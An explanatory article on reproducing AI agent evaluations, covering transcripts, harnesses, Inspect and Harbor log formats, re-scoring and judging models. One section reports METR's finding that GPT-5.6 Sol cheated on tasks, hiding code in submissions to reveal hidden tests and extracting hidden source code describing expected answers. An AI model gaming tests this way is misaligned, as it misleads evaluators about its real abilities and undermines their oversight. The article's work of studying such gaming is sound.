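# Reproducing agent evaluations: transcripts, caching and resumable runs

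## What it means to reproduce an agent evaluation

An agent evaluation tests an AI system that takes actions as well as answering questions. A language model receives a problem and some software tools, works through the problem step by step, and leaves a result that a program can check, such as repaired code or a finished game. Developers publish the scores, and others use them to compare models, often when the scores differ by two or three percentage points. Reproducing an evaluation means repeating all or part of it to see whether it gives a consistent score. People use "reproduce" for at least four different checks, from running a test script on saved files to paying for thousands of new attempts, and a result can pass one and fail another.

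### One attempt, from prompt to score

SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs released in October 2023, contains 2,294 problems, or *tasks*, from 12 popular Python projects. Each task comes from a real issue that a developer resolved with edits the project accepted. For example, django-9296 concerns the Paginator class in Django, a framework for building websites. Paginator splits a long list into pages, and programmers had to use a helper called `page_range` to loop over them. In the issue *Paginator just implement the __iter__ function*, a Django user, mlhamel, asked for the ordinary Python way of looping instead, which required adding a method of a few lines.

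In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) gave this task several times to Qwen3-32B, a medium-sized model that anyone can download, and printed two of the attempts side by side. An *attempt* is one agent's try at one task, from the first prompt to the score.

The *harness*, the software that launches, records and scores attempts, first starts a *sandbox*, an isolated container or virtual machine where the agent can do no damage. For SWE-bench, the sandbox is a Docker container with the project installed as it stood just before the developers' own fix. The issue text then goes to the *scaffold*, the program around the model that gives it tools, keeps its message history and calls it in a loop. A model alone only turns text into more text, so an agent is always a model plus a scaffold. Bjarnason and colleagues wrote a deliberately small scaffold, nano-agent,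 for their study.

At step *k* of the loop the scaffold sends the model the whole conversation so far, the context C_k. The model returns a response G_k, which may contain reasoning, ordinary text and tool calls. The scaffold carries out the tool calls in the sandbox and appends their output, R_k, to the history. After K steps the full sequence is

τ = C₁ ⊕ G₁ ⊕ R₁ ⊕ G₂ ⊕ R₂ ⊕ … ⊕ G_K ⊕ R_K

where ⊕ joins one stretch of text to the next and C₁ holds the instructions and the issue. Bjarnason and colleagues call τ a trajectory. The *transcript* of an attempt is this sequence together with a record of each model call and the final score.

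In the two Django attempts, the model's first 93 tokens (words or fragments of words) were the same, and the wording diverged at token 94. In one attempt, the model wrote that it would search for the Paginator class, and its first tool call searched only the file where it assumed the class was. This was the right file, but the model then inserted the new method in the wrong place and broke the file's syntax. In the other attempt, the model wrote that it would check the Django source code, and it searched a whole directory. The wider search led it to read the code more closely and make a correct edit.

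The *scorer*, which can be code, a test suite or a judging model, does the remaining work of turning an attempt into a score. SWE-bench's *Evaluation Harness Reference* describes a harness that prepares a container, applies the agent's edits to the code, runs the project's tests and grades the outcome. The most important tests are those that failed before the developers' original fix and passed after it. Of the two Django attempts, one failed and the other succeeded.

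A published score summarizes many such verdicts. Bjarnason and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 tasks that software engineers had checked. An *epoch* is one pass over all N tasks, and its score is *s*/N if the agent solves *s* of them. An *evaluation run* is the full set of attempts behind one reported score, so a run that averages ten epochs of 500 tasks has 5,000 attempts.

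These words are not standard. In Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source evaluation framework, a single problem is a "sample", and a "task" is the bundle of dataset, solver and scorer. In the institute's newer wording, the solver can be a single model call or a full agent that uses tools over many turns. An Inspect sample therefore corresponds to a task in the Django example.

### Why agent evaluations are hard to repeat

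In a question-answer test, the scorer compares each answer with a key, and a mistake on one question doesn't affect the next. An agent's steps depend on each other because each response becomes part of the context for the next one. In the Django case, a change of phrasing altered the first search, which altered what the model read, and the later steps diverged until the attempt received the opposite verdict. Attempts are also typically long. Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 attempts with 1.88 million tool calls and 25.58 billion tokens, an average of about 31 tool calls and 426,000 tokens per attempt. They expect even longer attempts to vary more, but leave the study of longer tasks to future work.

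The tools are also live, and the machine they run on affects the result. Terminal-Bench is a benchmark of command-line work. The research organisation Epoch AI describes each task as a folder with an instruction, a Docker environment and a test script. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports runs of Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource allowances, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks each time. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no cap on resources than with the benchmark's own specifications strictly enforced. One task, fitting a Bayesian network, shows how this happens. Some models start by installing the standard Python libraries for data science. Under a tight memory limit, the container crashes during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch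 with Python's built-in library and stay within the limit.

In Anthropic's strictest setting, infrastructure errors like these ended 5.8% of tasks, against 0.5% with no resource cap. When the engineers allowed three times the specified resources, errors fell to 2.1%, but the success rate stayed within the noise because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Above that level, the success rate rose faster than the errors fell, since the extra memory made heavier methods possible. The 6-point gap therefore comes partly from fewer crashes and partly from the test becoming easier.

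Other failures are not obvious. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that hit a model provider's rate limit, do not retry and return nothing useful. The harness then records a wrong answer, even though the connection caused the failure. The paper also reports that, on three benchmarks, agents met at least one obstacle in the environment, such as a crashed browser or a missing file, in roughly 40% of failed tasks.

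Repeating an agent evaluation is slow and expensive. Terminal-Bench 4.0 allows eight hours for each attempt, and a single leaderboard run used 6.5 billion tokens with Claude Opus 5 and 21.6 billion with Sonnet 5. Kapoor and colleagues report that a benchmark can take weeks if its tasks run one after another. Their own leaderboard took 21,730 attempts and cost about $40,000, and they still had to rely on single runs for most of their evaluations. Few outsiders will pay for a full repetition, so most will depend on whatever cheaper checks the original evaluator has made possible.

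### Four meanings of "reproducible"

| | What happens again | What the evaluator must keep | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-scoring | Only the scoring | The agent's final output or full transcript; the scorer | Does the score follow from what the agent did? |
| Replay | The attempt, with stored model responses or tool outputs in place of live ones | Every response and tool output in order; the scaffold; the starting state of the sandbox | Do the recorded steps lead to the recorded outcome? |
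| Exact re-run | The attempt, live and token for token | Model weights, serving software, hardware, settings, scaffold and sandbox | Does the same set-up always produce the same attempt? |
| Statistical replication | The evaluation run, live | The model version and full configuration; results per task; the stated uncertainty | Would a fresh run lead to the same score, within its margin of error? |

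*Re-scoring* takes the least work, since the agent produces nothing new. SWE-bench's scorer reads a file of saved edits, so anyone who has the file can run the tests again. For the smaller SWE-bench Lite, this takes about half an hour on a 16-core machine. Terminal-Bench's version numbers show whether a change requires re-scoring or a new run. A change to the tests or the judging model raises the middle number and means "regrade", so the old attempts remain valid but need new scores. A change to the instructions, tools or resource limits raises the first number and means "rerun", because the agent would be working under different conditions. Re-scoring fails when the scorer needs something that nobody saved. For instance, a test that inspects a container's whole file system cannot run on saved edits alone.

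*Replay* feeds the stored model responses from an attempt into a fresh sandbox. Replaying the failed Django attempt should misplace the same method and break the same file. If it does not, the sandbox has changed since the original attempt. The weakness is that each stored response depends on the output before it, so once a live tool returns something new, the rest of the recording no longer applies.

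Replay can in principle also show why an attempt failed. Kapoor and colleagues could identify where their agents went wrong, but could not tell whether fixing an error would have led to success or just to another error. They write that to find out, they would have had to save the state of the agent and environment at each failure and continue from there with the error corrected, which was beyond their budget.

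An *exact re-run* produces the same output from the same input, as programmers normally expect of software. But identical requests to the same model can get different answers, even at temperature zero, where the model should always choose its most probable next token. This happens largely because of how servers round numbers and process many requests together.

Both Django attempts ran at temperature zero. Bjarnason and colleagues served Qwen3-32B themselves and kept the configuration the same, but their attempts still diverged. They conclude that determinism isn't achievable in practice with current serving software. Anthropic's claim that identical hardware for the scaffold and the model would ensure perfect reproducibility therefore looks too optimistic, though Anthropic adds that this may not be practical. Reproducing a run is even harder for someone who rents a model through a provider's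 interface, because the provider controls the weights, software and hardware.

*Statistical replication* compares overall scores rather than individual attempts. The agent may fail django-9296 in one run and solve it in the next, as long as the averages over all tasks agree within the stated uncertainty. Many published scores, however, come from one attempt per task and have no margin of error, and in the study by Bjarnason and colleagues identical runs differed by several percentage points. If a second team gets 31% where the first reported 33%, and neither gives a margin of error, nobody can tell whether the replication succeeded.

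### The harness as part of the measurement

A replication also has to keep more than the model the same, including the harness. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based games without instructions, so the agent has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, gives GPT-6 Astra two scores on the same games in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*: 62.7% with its Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness. Both scores came out on 3 September 2026, and *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) reported them the same day.

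The two harnesses differ in what they carry over from the model's earlier requests. With the Standard harness, Astra keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its models to preserve hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations (compaction). In the Django example's terms, these functions belong to the scaffold, but ARC Prize, like much of the field, uses "harness" to cover the scaffold too.

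The two headline scores differ in reasoning effort as well as harness, so they don't isolate the harness's effect. The 62.7% came from the Standard harness at "max" effort, and the 99.9% from the Provider Adapter at "high". ARC Prize also published scores at equal effort, and the Provider Adapter leads at every setting, though by very different margins. Its lead is about 36 points at "max" (98.6% against 62.7%), 45 at "high" (99.9% against 54.8%) and 80 at "low" (98.0% against 17.5%). With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% through the Provider Adapter, well above its best result with the Standard harness. The 99.9% run also cost less than the 62.7% run, at about $19,000 against $26,000.

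OpenAI had described the mechanism some weeks earlier, for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness at that time discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping messages, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in the set-up that gives its model a higher score, but ARC Prize's own figures for Astra suggest the same effect.

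Both of Astra's scores are valid. ARC Prize treats the Standard harness as the fair basis for comparing models from different companies, and the Provider Adapter as a test of what a model can do with the tools its maker built for it. It now reports both scores, with labels. Without the labels, the scores can mislead. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a comparison that spread widely after the launch, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's figure came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness, and TNW admits that its own launch coverage printed the two side by side without mentioning the difference.

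## What a transcript record contains and how it is stored

Readers can tell GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores apart only because ARC Prize now labels each one with its harness. A complete record of the attempts would show the difference without a label, because it would include the messages the model received on every turn. Re-scoring a run requires the least complete record, but to find out why a new run gives a different score, the record must cover the whole set-up.

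### What a stranger needs

| Item | What it lets a stranger check |
|---|---|
| Exact model version | Which model produced the responses, and whether another model stood in for it on some calls |
| Generation settings, such as temperature and reasoning effort | Whether a new run asks the model for the same kind of response |
| System prompt | What the agent knew and had to obey besides the task itself |
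| Tool definitions | What the agent could do, and how the scaffold described this to the model |
| Every message | Whether the model received what the scaffold should have sent |
| Tool outputs | Whether a fresh sandbox still responds as the old one did |
| Errors and retries | Whether a failure came from the agent or from the connection |
| Token use | What the attempt cost, and whether it ran into a limit |
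| Scorer output | Whether the verdict follows from the agent's work |
| Code version | Whether the same settings still mean the same thing |
| Container image digest | Whether the sandbox starts from the same files |
| Timestamps | Whether a time limit cut the attempt short, and what state outside services were in that day |

### The Inspect log

Inspect, the framework from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), writes one log for each evaluation run. UK AISI explains how to use these logs in *Log Files* and lists their fields in *inspect_ai.log*. A log's header describes the whole run, and the records of single attempts follow. Logs can reach several gigabytes, so Inspect lets a reader open the header alone.

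The header holds the benchmark's name and version, the identifiers of its tasks, the model's name and generation settings, the limits on each attempt and the time of creation. The plan lists the solvers, Inspect's building blocks for scaffolds, and their parameters. Other parts hold the overall scores and the total token use. The command `inspect log export-config` turns the configuration into a file that anyone with the same code can use to start a new run.

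Inspect records the address of the Git repository, the exact commit and a "dirty" flag, which marks uncommitted changes or untracked files. When the flag is on, someone who downloads that commit may not get the code that was run. Inspect also records the versions of software packages, because the same settings can mean different things in different releases. For example, UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) shows that until July 2026 Inspect counted the first try of a model request towards the setting `max_retries`, so a run with the value 1 never retried a failed request. Since the fix, the same value allows one retry.

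Another change that month affected scores directly. For answers that need judgment, Inspect's standard scorers use a second model as the grader, and sometimes its grade is unreadable. Inspect used to count these attempts as incorrect, but newer versions leave them out of the rate. If 50 of 100 attempts are correct and 5 others have unreadable grades, the score rises from 50% to 52.6% (50 of 95) with no change in the agent.

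The log contains less detail about the sandbox. Inspect records the sandbox's type, such as Docker, and an optional configuration file, but the listed fields don't include an image digest. An image is the saved file system from which Docker starts a container, and a digest is a hash of the image's contents, so it changes whenever they do. A configuration file often refers to an image by a tag, such as "latest", which the publisher can later attach to a different image. Since May 2026, Inspect has skipped the download when a machine already has an image with the right name, so two machines could run the same configuration file on different images and produce logs with identical sandbox entries. An evaluator can rule this out by naming the image by its digest in the configuration file, or by adding the digest to the log's free-form metadata field.

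Operators can change some settings during a run, including time-outs and token limits. The log keeps the launch settings and records each change with its time and author. Each attempt's record also shows the token, message and time limits that applied to it, since these may differ between attempts in the same run.

The record of an attempt contains the task text, the target answer, the files and script that prepared the sandbox, the final conversation, the scores, the token use, and the start and finish times. It also shows which limit or error, if any, ended the attempt, and whether a fallback model answered some of the requests. Without this last entry, a reader would attribute the fallback model's answers to the model being evaluated.

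The most detailed part of the record is Inspect's ordered list of events. In mid-2026 Inspect had 23 kinds of event, including model calls, tool calls and scores. If the failed Django attempt had run in Inspect, its list would begin with the first model call, including the full input and the response. The search for the Paginator class would come next, with its arguments and output, then the next model call, and so on to the failed tests.

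The final conversation can differ from the events. The conversation contains the message history at the end, while a model event records what the model received in one call. Until late October 2026, a bug could change the logged inputs and outputs when an agent edited an earlier message in place. Older logs of agents that do this may show the edited message instead of the one the model read.

Inspect can also restart an attempt that hits an error. The record then contains the whole final try, but for each earlier try it contains only the error and the events from the last model call onward. This is usually enough to identify what stopped the agent, such as a network failure. It doesn't show whether the agent had been on course to solve the task, which matters for judging how retries affect a score.

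Every log has a status of "started", "success", "cancelled" or "error", which UK AISI tells users to check before they analyse anything. "Success" means the run finished, however well the agent did, and a log that stays at "started" comes from a run that is still going or has crashed. Evaluators can let a run finish despite errors in some attempts, so readers also have to compare the number of attempts planned with the number that finished without error. If 500 attempts were planned, 20 crashed and 288 succeeded, the score is 60% over the 480 that finished but 57.6% over all 500.

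### Raw requests and responses

By default, an Inspect log records only part of what passed between the harness and the model provider. Inspect keeps messages in a common form and translates them into each provider's format. It saves the translated request and the raw response only for the first few calls to each model (five since April 2026, according to the UK AISI changelog) and for every call that ends in an error. Evaluators have to switch on `--log-model-api` to save them all. In a run of 5,000 attempts with about 30 model calls each, the default would keep five successful exchanges out of about 150,000.

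UK AISI reasons that a few examples are enough to verify that requests and responses have the expected form, so Inspect need not store every call. A few examples will reveal a mistake that affects every request, such as a missing tool definition, but they may miss one that appears only under certain conditions. In October 2026, for instance, UK AISI fixed Inspect's connections to two providers, Groq and Mistral, so that a tool's error message reaches the model. In older logs for these providers, an error may appear among the events even though the model never received it. Readers can check this only in the raw request, and a tool error can easily come after the fifth call.

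Inspect now keeps the identifiers that providers assign to requests and responses, regardless of the setting. For OpenAI, Anthropic, Groq, Mistral and Amazon's Bedrock service, the log holds the identifier and HTTP status code of every request made to get a response, including retries, except for batched requests. An evaluator can use an identifier to ask the provider about a specific request, but it is of little use to other people because their accounts have no record of that request. UK AISI added this feature in early October 2026, so most existing logs lack this information.

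### Why long attempts fill so much space

Saving every request in full is expensive because each one repeats the conversation so far. Suppose that each turn adds *k* tokens. The first request then contains *k* tokens, the second 2*k* and the *N*th *Nk*, so a log that stores every request whole contains

*k* + 2*k* + … + *Nk* = *kN*(*N* + 1)/2

tokens. For 200 turns of 1,000 tokens, this comes to 20.1 million tokens, although the conversation itself is only 200,000 tokens long. With 400 turns it would be 80.2 million, or four times as much for an attempt twice as long. At roughly four bytes of text per token, the 200-turn attempt would take up about 80 megabytes before compression, and a run of 5,000 such attempts about 400 gigabytes. If the log stored each message once, the whole run would need about 4 gigabytes.

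Inspect now stores messages that recur in model calls in a shared pool, and each model event contains references to positions in the pool instead of the messages themselves. It uses attachments to do the same for images and other large blocks of content that occur in several places. Inspect's functions can restore the original content, and UK AISI recommends using them instead of reading the files directly.

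UK AISI introduced the pool in April 2026, together with a newer compression method called zstd. It reports that the two changes made logs about ten times smaller on typical agent benchmarks, such as SWE-bench and Cybench, a set of computer-security challenges. The savings were much greater for longer tasks, as the formula predicts, since storing requests whole takes (*N* + 1)/2 times the space of storing each message once, and this ratio grows with the number of turns. The tenfold reduction isn't a direct test of the formula, because it includes the effect of zstd and because logs contain more than model inputs.

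The pool also covers raw requests, so saving all of them should take much less space than it used to. This weakens the case for keeping only the first five.

Inspect's default log format, the binary `.eval` file, is typically an eighth of the size of the same log in plain JSON. A program can also read one attempt at a time from an `.eval` file, whereas the log viewer can be slow to open JSON files above 50 megabytes. Evaluators can save more space by leaving out images, but unlike pooling messages, this is irreversible. If an agent works from screenshots, leaving them out removes most of what the model saw from the log.

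### Harbor's transcript format

Harbor, the harness for Terminal-Bench, creates a directory for each attempt, whereas Inspect adds all attempts to one log. The directory holds the agent's files, the scorer's files, a configuration file and a result file. Harbor can also copy chosen files out of the sandbox, and it writes a manifest that lists them and records whether each copy succeeded.

The transcript is a file in the Agent Trajectory Interchange Format (ATIF). Harbor produces these files for its own reference agent, Terminus-2, and for agents from other developers, including Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. The developers of the programming language Go (2026) have set out the format's fields in code. A file starts with the agent's name and version, the model's name and the tool definitions. Numbered steps follow, each of which is a system prompt, a user message or an agent turn. A turn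 can include the message, reasoning text and reasoning effort, tool calls, each tool's output, token counts and cost.

ATIF files contain less information than Inspect logs. The Go definition has no field for the temperature, the score, the commit of the benchmark's code or the image digest, though developers can add any of these in the fields for extra data. Harbor's configuration and result files contain some of this information. A reader who receives only the transcript file can see what the agent did but not how it was scored.

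ATIF can hold more detail than a record of messages. Its optional fields store token numbers, which identify exactly the tokens that the model read and produced, and the probability of each output token. Harbor's *Agent Trajectory Format (ATIF)* lists the token fields as additions in versions 1.3 and 1.4 and mentions reinforcement learning, a method of training models, as the purpose of the first. The token numbers also help with reproduction, because the same text can sometimes correspond to different sequences of tokens. When two attempts diverge, as in the Django example, the exact point is easiest to find from these numbers. Terminus-2 saves them only on request.

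Terminus-2 also parses each response before saving it. By default, the transcript separates the message from the tool calls to make it easier to read, while the `raw_content` setting preserves the model's exact text instead. With default settings, Inspect and Terminus-2 therefore keep a readable record of every step, but not the exact form of every response.

ATIF's main advantage is that it works across agents. Claude Code and Codex each keep a session file in their own format, and Harbor can load such a file without loss, but only into the agent that wrote it. An ATIF file from one agent can start a session in another. The conversion keeps the supported messages, tool calls and tool results, but may drop system messages, images and details specific to the original agent. Evaluators can keep both files if they want to reload a session without loss and also be able to move it to another agent.

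### Reasoning that providers withhold

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or call a tool. Evaluators who run an open model such as Qwen3-32B on their own servers can save all of this text, but they get less from closed models. According to the UK AISI changelog, Inspect has requested a "summarized" display of Claude's reasoning from Anthropic since April 2026, so the log contains a summary. Inspect can receive OpenAI's reasoning as encrypted content, which a scaffold can send back with the next request but can't read.

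OpenAI's and Anthropic's models still depended on having their earlier reasoning sent back to them in October 2026, when UK AISI fixed two faults in how Inspect handles it. Inspect had been counting OpenAI reasoning twice when sending it back. Some Claude models had also rejected requests because a block of reasoning had an invalid signature, a code that shows whether anyone has altered the block.

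The gap makes a result harder to explain, but it doesn't prevent re-scoring or replay. The scorer works from the agent's answer or the state of the sandbox, and the tool calls needed for replay are visible. In the Django example, Bjarnason and colleagues could trace the opposite verdicts to a few words that came before the first search. If the log holds only a summary of those words, or an encrypted block, nobody outside the company can repeat that analysis.

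Encrypted reasoning is still worth saving because readers can check whether the harness sent it back with later requests, even though they can't decrypt it. This can affect results. Keeping reasoning between moves was one of the two changes that raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3.

Token counts give a rough idea of how much reasoning is missing. But until July 2026, Inspect's output count excluded thinking tokens for Google's Gemini models and included them for OpenAI's and Anthropic's, so comparisons based on older logs understate Gemini's output.

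### History that compaction removes

Compaction creates a different problem, because text missing from the model's context may still be in the file. Terminus-2 compacts its history when fewer than 8,000 tokens are free in the model's context. It pauses the attempt and has the model summarise the conversation. In a second call, the model receives only the summary and asks about anything important that seems to be missing. In a third, it answers those questions from the full history. The agent then continues with only the system prompt, the task, the summary, the questions and the answers in its context.

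When the main agent's history is summarized during a run, Harbor by default still writes all the agent's steps into one transcript and puts the calls that produced the summary in separate files. The steps after the summary then look like a continuation of the earlier ones, and Harbor's documentation warns that the model's true history can't be recovered from the main file. For example, an agent might retry a failed command 50 steps later because a summary in between left out the failure, and in the default transcript the retry can look like a careless mistake.

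The `linear_history` setting avoids the ambiguity by making Harbor start a new file after each summary, so that each file matches what the model received. Harbor presents this setting mainly as a way to prepare training data, but anyone who wants to explain an agent's behaviour from its transcript needs the same information.

Compaction is less orderly when the conversation overflows before Terminus-2 has summarized it. Terminus-2 first removes the most recent messages, in pairs, until there is room to write a summary. If that summary fails and a simpler version fails too, the agent continues with only the system prompt, the task and the current terminal state. The agent may therefore lose its record of its latest changes, although the changes remain in the sandbox.

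Inspect's model events make compaction easier to follow because they contain the input to each call, and since April 2026 the log has also included the compaction settings. But until early October 2026, Inspect could drop the task's instructions from the recorded conversation when an overflow forced a compaction. Scorers read that conversation, so a judging model may have graded an answer without seeing the question. Inspect can also leave compaction to the provider. The log can then contain only what the provider sends back, so the evaluator depends on the provider to find out what the summary left out.

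### State inside the sandbox

A transcript shows the sandbox only through the agent's commands and their output. The output may be incomplete because Inspect truncates tool results that exceed a maximum length before the model receives them. Files the agent created or changed are not in the conversation unless the agent printed them.

Harbor's *Loading Trajectories* describes how an evaluator can load the conversation from an earlier attempt into a new one, so the agent continues with the old history as its context. Harbor doesn't restore the files from that attempt. In the Django task, the agent would have a history in which it had already added the new method to Paginator, but the Django code in its sandbox would be unchanged.

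Rerunning the recorded commands can rebuild the files, as long as the sandbox starts from the same image and the commands don't depend on the network, the time or randomness. Otherwise, the evaluator has to save the files during the original attempt. Which files to save depends on the scorer, and some tests need a copy of the container's whole file system. That copy doesn't include running programs or their memory, so if a test sends requests to a server the agent started, someone has to restart the server before running the test on the saved files.

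## Re-scoring, auditing and publishing saved transcripts

An evaluator who finds a mistake in a scorer can fix it and re-score the saved transcripts, without paying to run the agent again. Transcripts also let other people check how agents got their scores and whether the benchmark worked as intended. Evaluators don't always publish them, because a transcript can reveal test answers, passwords or a provider's confidential information.

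### Correcting a score

AssistantBench is a benchmark of time-consuming web searches. It tells agents to return a blank answer if they can't find the information. When Kapoor and colleagues ran it, their scaffold gave the conflicting instruction to return an answer and set a success flag to false. Some agents set the flag and explained what they couldn't find. The scorer graded the explanation as if it were an answer.

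Suppose an agent attempts 33 tasks, the number in their runs. It answers 20, 8 of them correctly, leaves 8 blank and writes an explanation for the other 5. The scorer counts the explanations as answers, so the agent's precision (the share of its answers that are correct) is 8/25, or 32%. A corrected scorer that reads the flag would give 8/20, or 40%, for the same agent behavior.

With Inspect, the evaluator can load the log, run the corrected scorer over the saved attempts with `inspect score`, recompute the overall metrics and write the result to disk. If only a few verdicts are wrong, a person can change them individually with `edit_score()`. Each edit records the new value, an optional explanation, who made it and the reason, such as a bug in the grading model. Inspect keeps the original score and every later edit in a score history, adds an event to the attempt's record and, by default,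 recomputes the metrics.

UK AISI warns that an edit changes only the copy of the log in memory until the evaluator writes it back to disk. It also warns that new metadata replaces the old metadata instead of adding to it, so a grading model's written reasons can disappear from the current score and remain only in the history. If the evaluation used a custom metric, the evaluator has to load the code that defines it before making the edit. Otherwise Inspect stops with an error and leaves the log unchanged.

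The history records honest corrections, but it can't prove that nobody tampered with the log, because Inspect also lets people load a log, change any field directly and save it. Whoever writes a log controls everything in it. An evaluator can let readers detect later changes by publishing a hash of the original file on the day the score comes out, but readers still have to trust that the file was accurate on that day.

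Re-scoring a log with `inspect score` runs code named in the log, so UK AISI advises re-scoring only logs from a trusted source. Reading a log or recomputing its metrics doesn't load that code unless the user chooses to trust the log.

### When re-scoring fails

A scorer may need a sandbox that no longer exists, or a server that ran inside it. Benchmark designers can reduce this problem by scoring from evidence that is easy to save. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from Apple in which agents use images and 511 simulated tools for tasks such as filling a shopping cart. One of its scorers compares snapshots of the simulated apps' data from before and after an attempt to check for the changes the task required. An evaluator who saves both snapshots can repeat this check at any time without the apps.

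The benchmark's other scorer is a judging model, which receives the conversation, the tool calls and their results, and all the images. It checks the facts the agent extracted against those images. If an evaluator left the images out of the saved transcript to save space, a new judge couldn't make this check.

Re-scoring also can't repair a fault that changed the agent's behaviour. AssistantBench includes an instruction not to guess. Kapoor and colleagues found that some models, including Claude Opus 4.1, declined to answer even when they had found the right information, because they weren't sure it was sufficient. A corrected scorer has no answers to grade in those cases, so we would need a new run to find out how the agents would do without the instruction.

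### Three time horizons from one set of attempts

Even when a scorer has no bug, people can reasonably disagree about what should count as success. In June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, published three results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from the same evaluation. Each is a 50% time horizon, which is how long a task takes a person when the model completes tasks of that length half the time.

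| How METR counts attempts with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the environment or using strategies that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In some attempts, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating from Sol than from any other public model it had tested with the same type of scaffold.

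Each way of counting attempts that involve cheating is defensible but has a problem. If cheating counts as failure, the score may be too low, because the agent might have been able to solve the task honestly. If it counts as success, the score partly measures how easy it is to pass the tests by cheating. Excluding these attempts would be neutral only if the agent cheated equally often on easy and hard tasks. In this case, excluding them left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

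The problem is worse because METR's suite has few long tasks. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, so a few verdicts can move the estimate a long way and change how models compare. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* observes that, at 11.3 hours, Sol is about level with Claude Opus 4.6. That value also puts Sol below Claude Mythos Preview, which reached at least 16 hours. The other two values put Sol far above both models.

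METR doesn't consider any of the three values a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. The 11.3-hour and 71-hour values also depend on METR finding the cheating, because any it missed still counts as success. METR believes the prompts and exact task wording affect how often models cheat, but testing that would take new attempts with different instructions.

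### Re-scoring with a judging model

A language model used as a judge can give different verdicts on the same transcript, whereas a test suite usually gives the same verdict when it is rerun on the same files. When Ma and colleagues ran their judge repeatedly on fixed transcripts, the overall success rate had a standard deviation below 1.3 percentage points.

This is small compared with the gaps between strong and weak models in their results, but the verdicts on individual attempts may be less stable than the average. The benchmark has 258 tasks, so one verdict is worth about 0.4 points. If a second round of judging turned 6 passes into failures and 5 failures into passes, 11 verdicts would change but the score would move by only 0.4 points. Anyone who studies particular attempts therefore needs the verdicts themselves, along with the judge's version and prompt.

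The choice of judge affects results more than chance does. Ma and colleagues asked three experts to label the same 100 transcripts, treated the majority label as correct, and compared four judging models against it. The experts passed 44 of the 100.

| Judge | Passed by the judge | Share of failed attempts it passed | Share of successful attempts it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 34 | 3.6% | 27.3% |
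| GPT-5.4 | 28 | 3.6% | 40.9% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 46 | 16.1% | 15.9% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 51 | 17.9% | 6.8% |

They chose Sonnet because it rarely passes a failed attempt, and they describe their published scores as a lower bound on true performance. When they re-scored all the transcripts with other judges, Qwen 3.5-27B's success rate as an agent was 34.9% with Sonnet, 39.5% with Gemini and 47.3% with the larger Qwen model. The order of the agents stayed nearly the same, with rank correlations between judges of 0.95 to 0.99. A ranking from one judge is therefore fairly safe to use, but scores from different judges shouldn't appear in the same table.

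In principle, an evaluator could correct for a judge's known errors. If the judge passes a share *a* of failed attempts and fails a share *b* of successful ones, a true success rate *p* produces an observed rate

*q* = *p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a*

and therefore

*p* = (*q* − *a*)/(1 − *a* − *b*).

For Qwen 3.5-27B, this correction gives 45% from Sonnet's verdicts, 34% from Gemini's and 39% from Qwen's. The corrected values are almost as far apart as the originals, and Sonnet's has moved from lowest to highest. One reason is that the error rates come from only 100 transcripts. Another is that none of them came from Qwen 3.5-27B, and a judge may make different mistakes with different agents.

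A judge that runs only on a company's servers can also become unavailable. Ma and colleagues recommend the larger Qwen model as a reproducible alternative because anyone can download it. Its agreement with the experts was slightly higher than Sonnet's (87% against 86%), though it is more lenient. Verdicts may still differ even with the same downloaded weights, since Bjarnason and colleagues got different output from a model they served themselves.

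### Auditing the Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Transcripts can also reveal problems that nobody was looking for. Kapoor and colleagues audited some of the attempts on their Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which covers 9 models and 9 benchmarks in web navigation, software engineering, scientific research and customer service. The leaderboard's 21,730 attempts produced 2.5 billion tokens of model calls, and the team released the logs.

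In 21 of 36 comparisons, more reasoning effort did not improve a model's score. On Online Mind2Web, a benchmark of website navigation, one combination of model and scaffold cost nine times as much as another, and their accuracy differed by two percentage points. The scores are now old. The best result on CORE-Bench, in which agents reproduce published research by running the papers' code, was 51%, but in December 2025 Kapoor declared on the leaderboard's *Insights* page that Claude Opus 4.5 had solved the benchmark using a newer scaffold, Claude Code.

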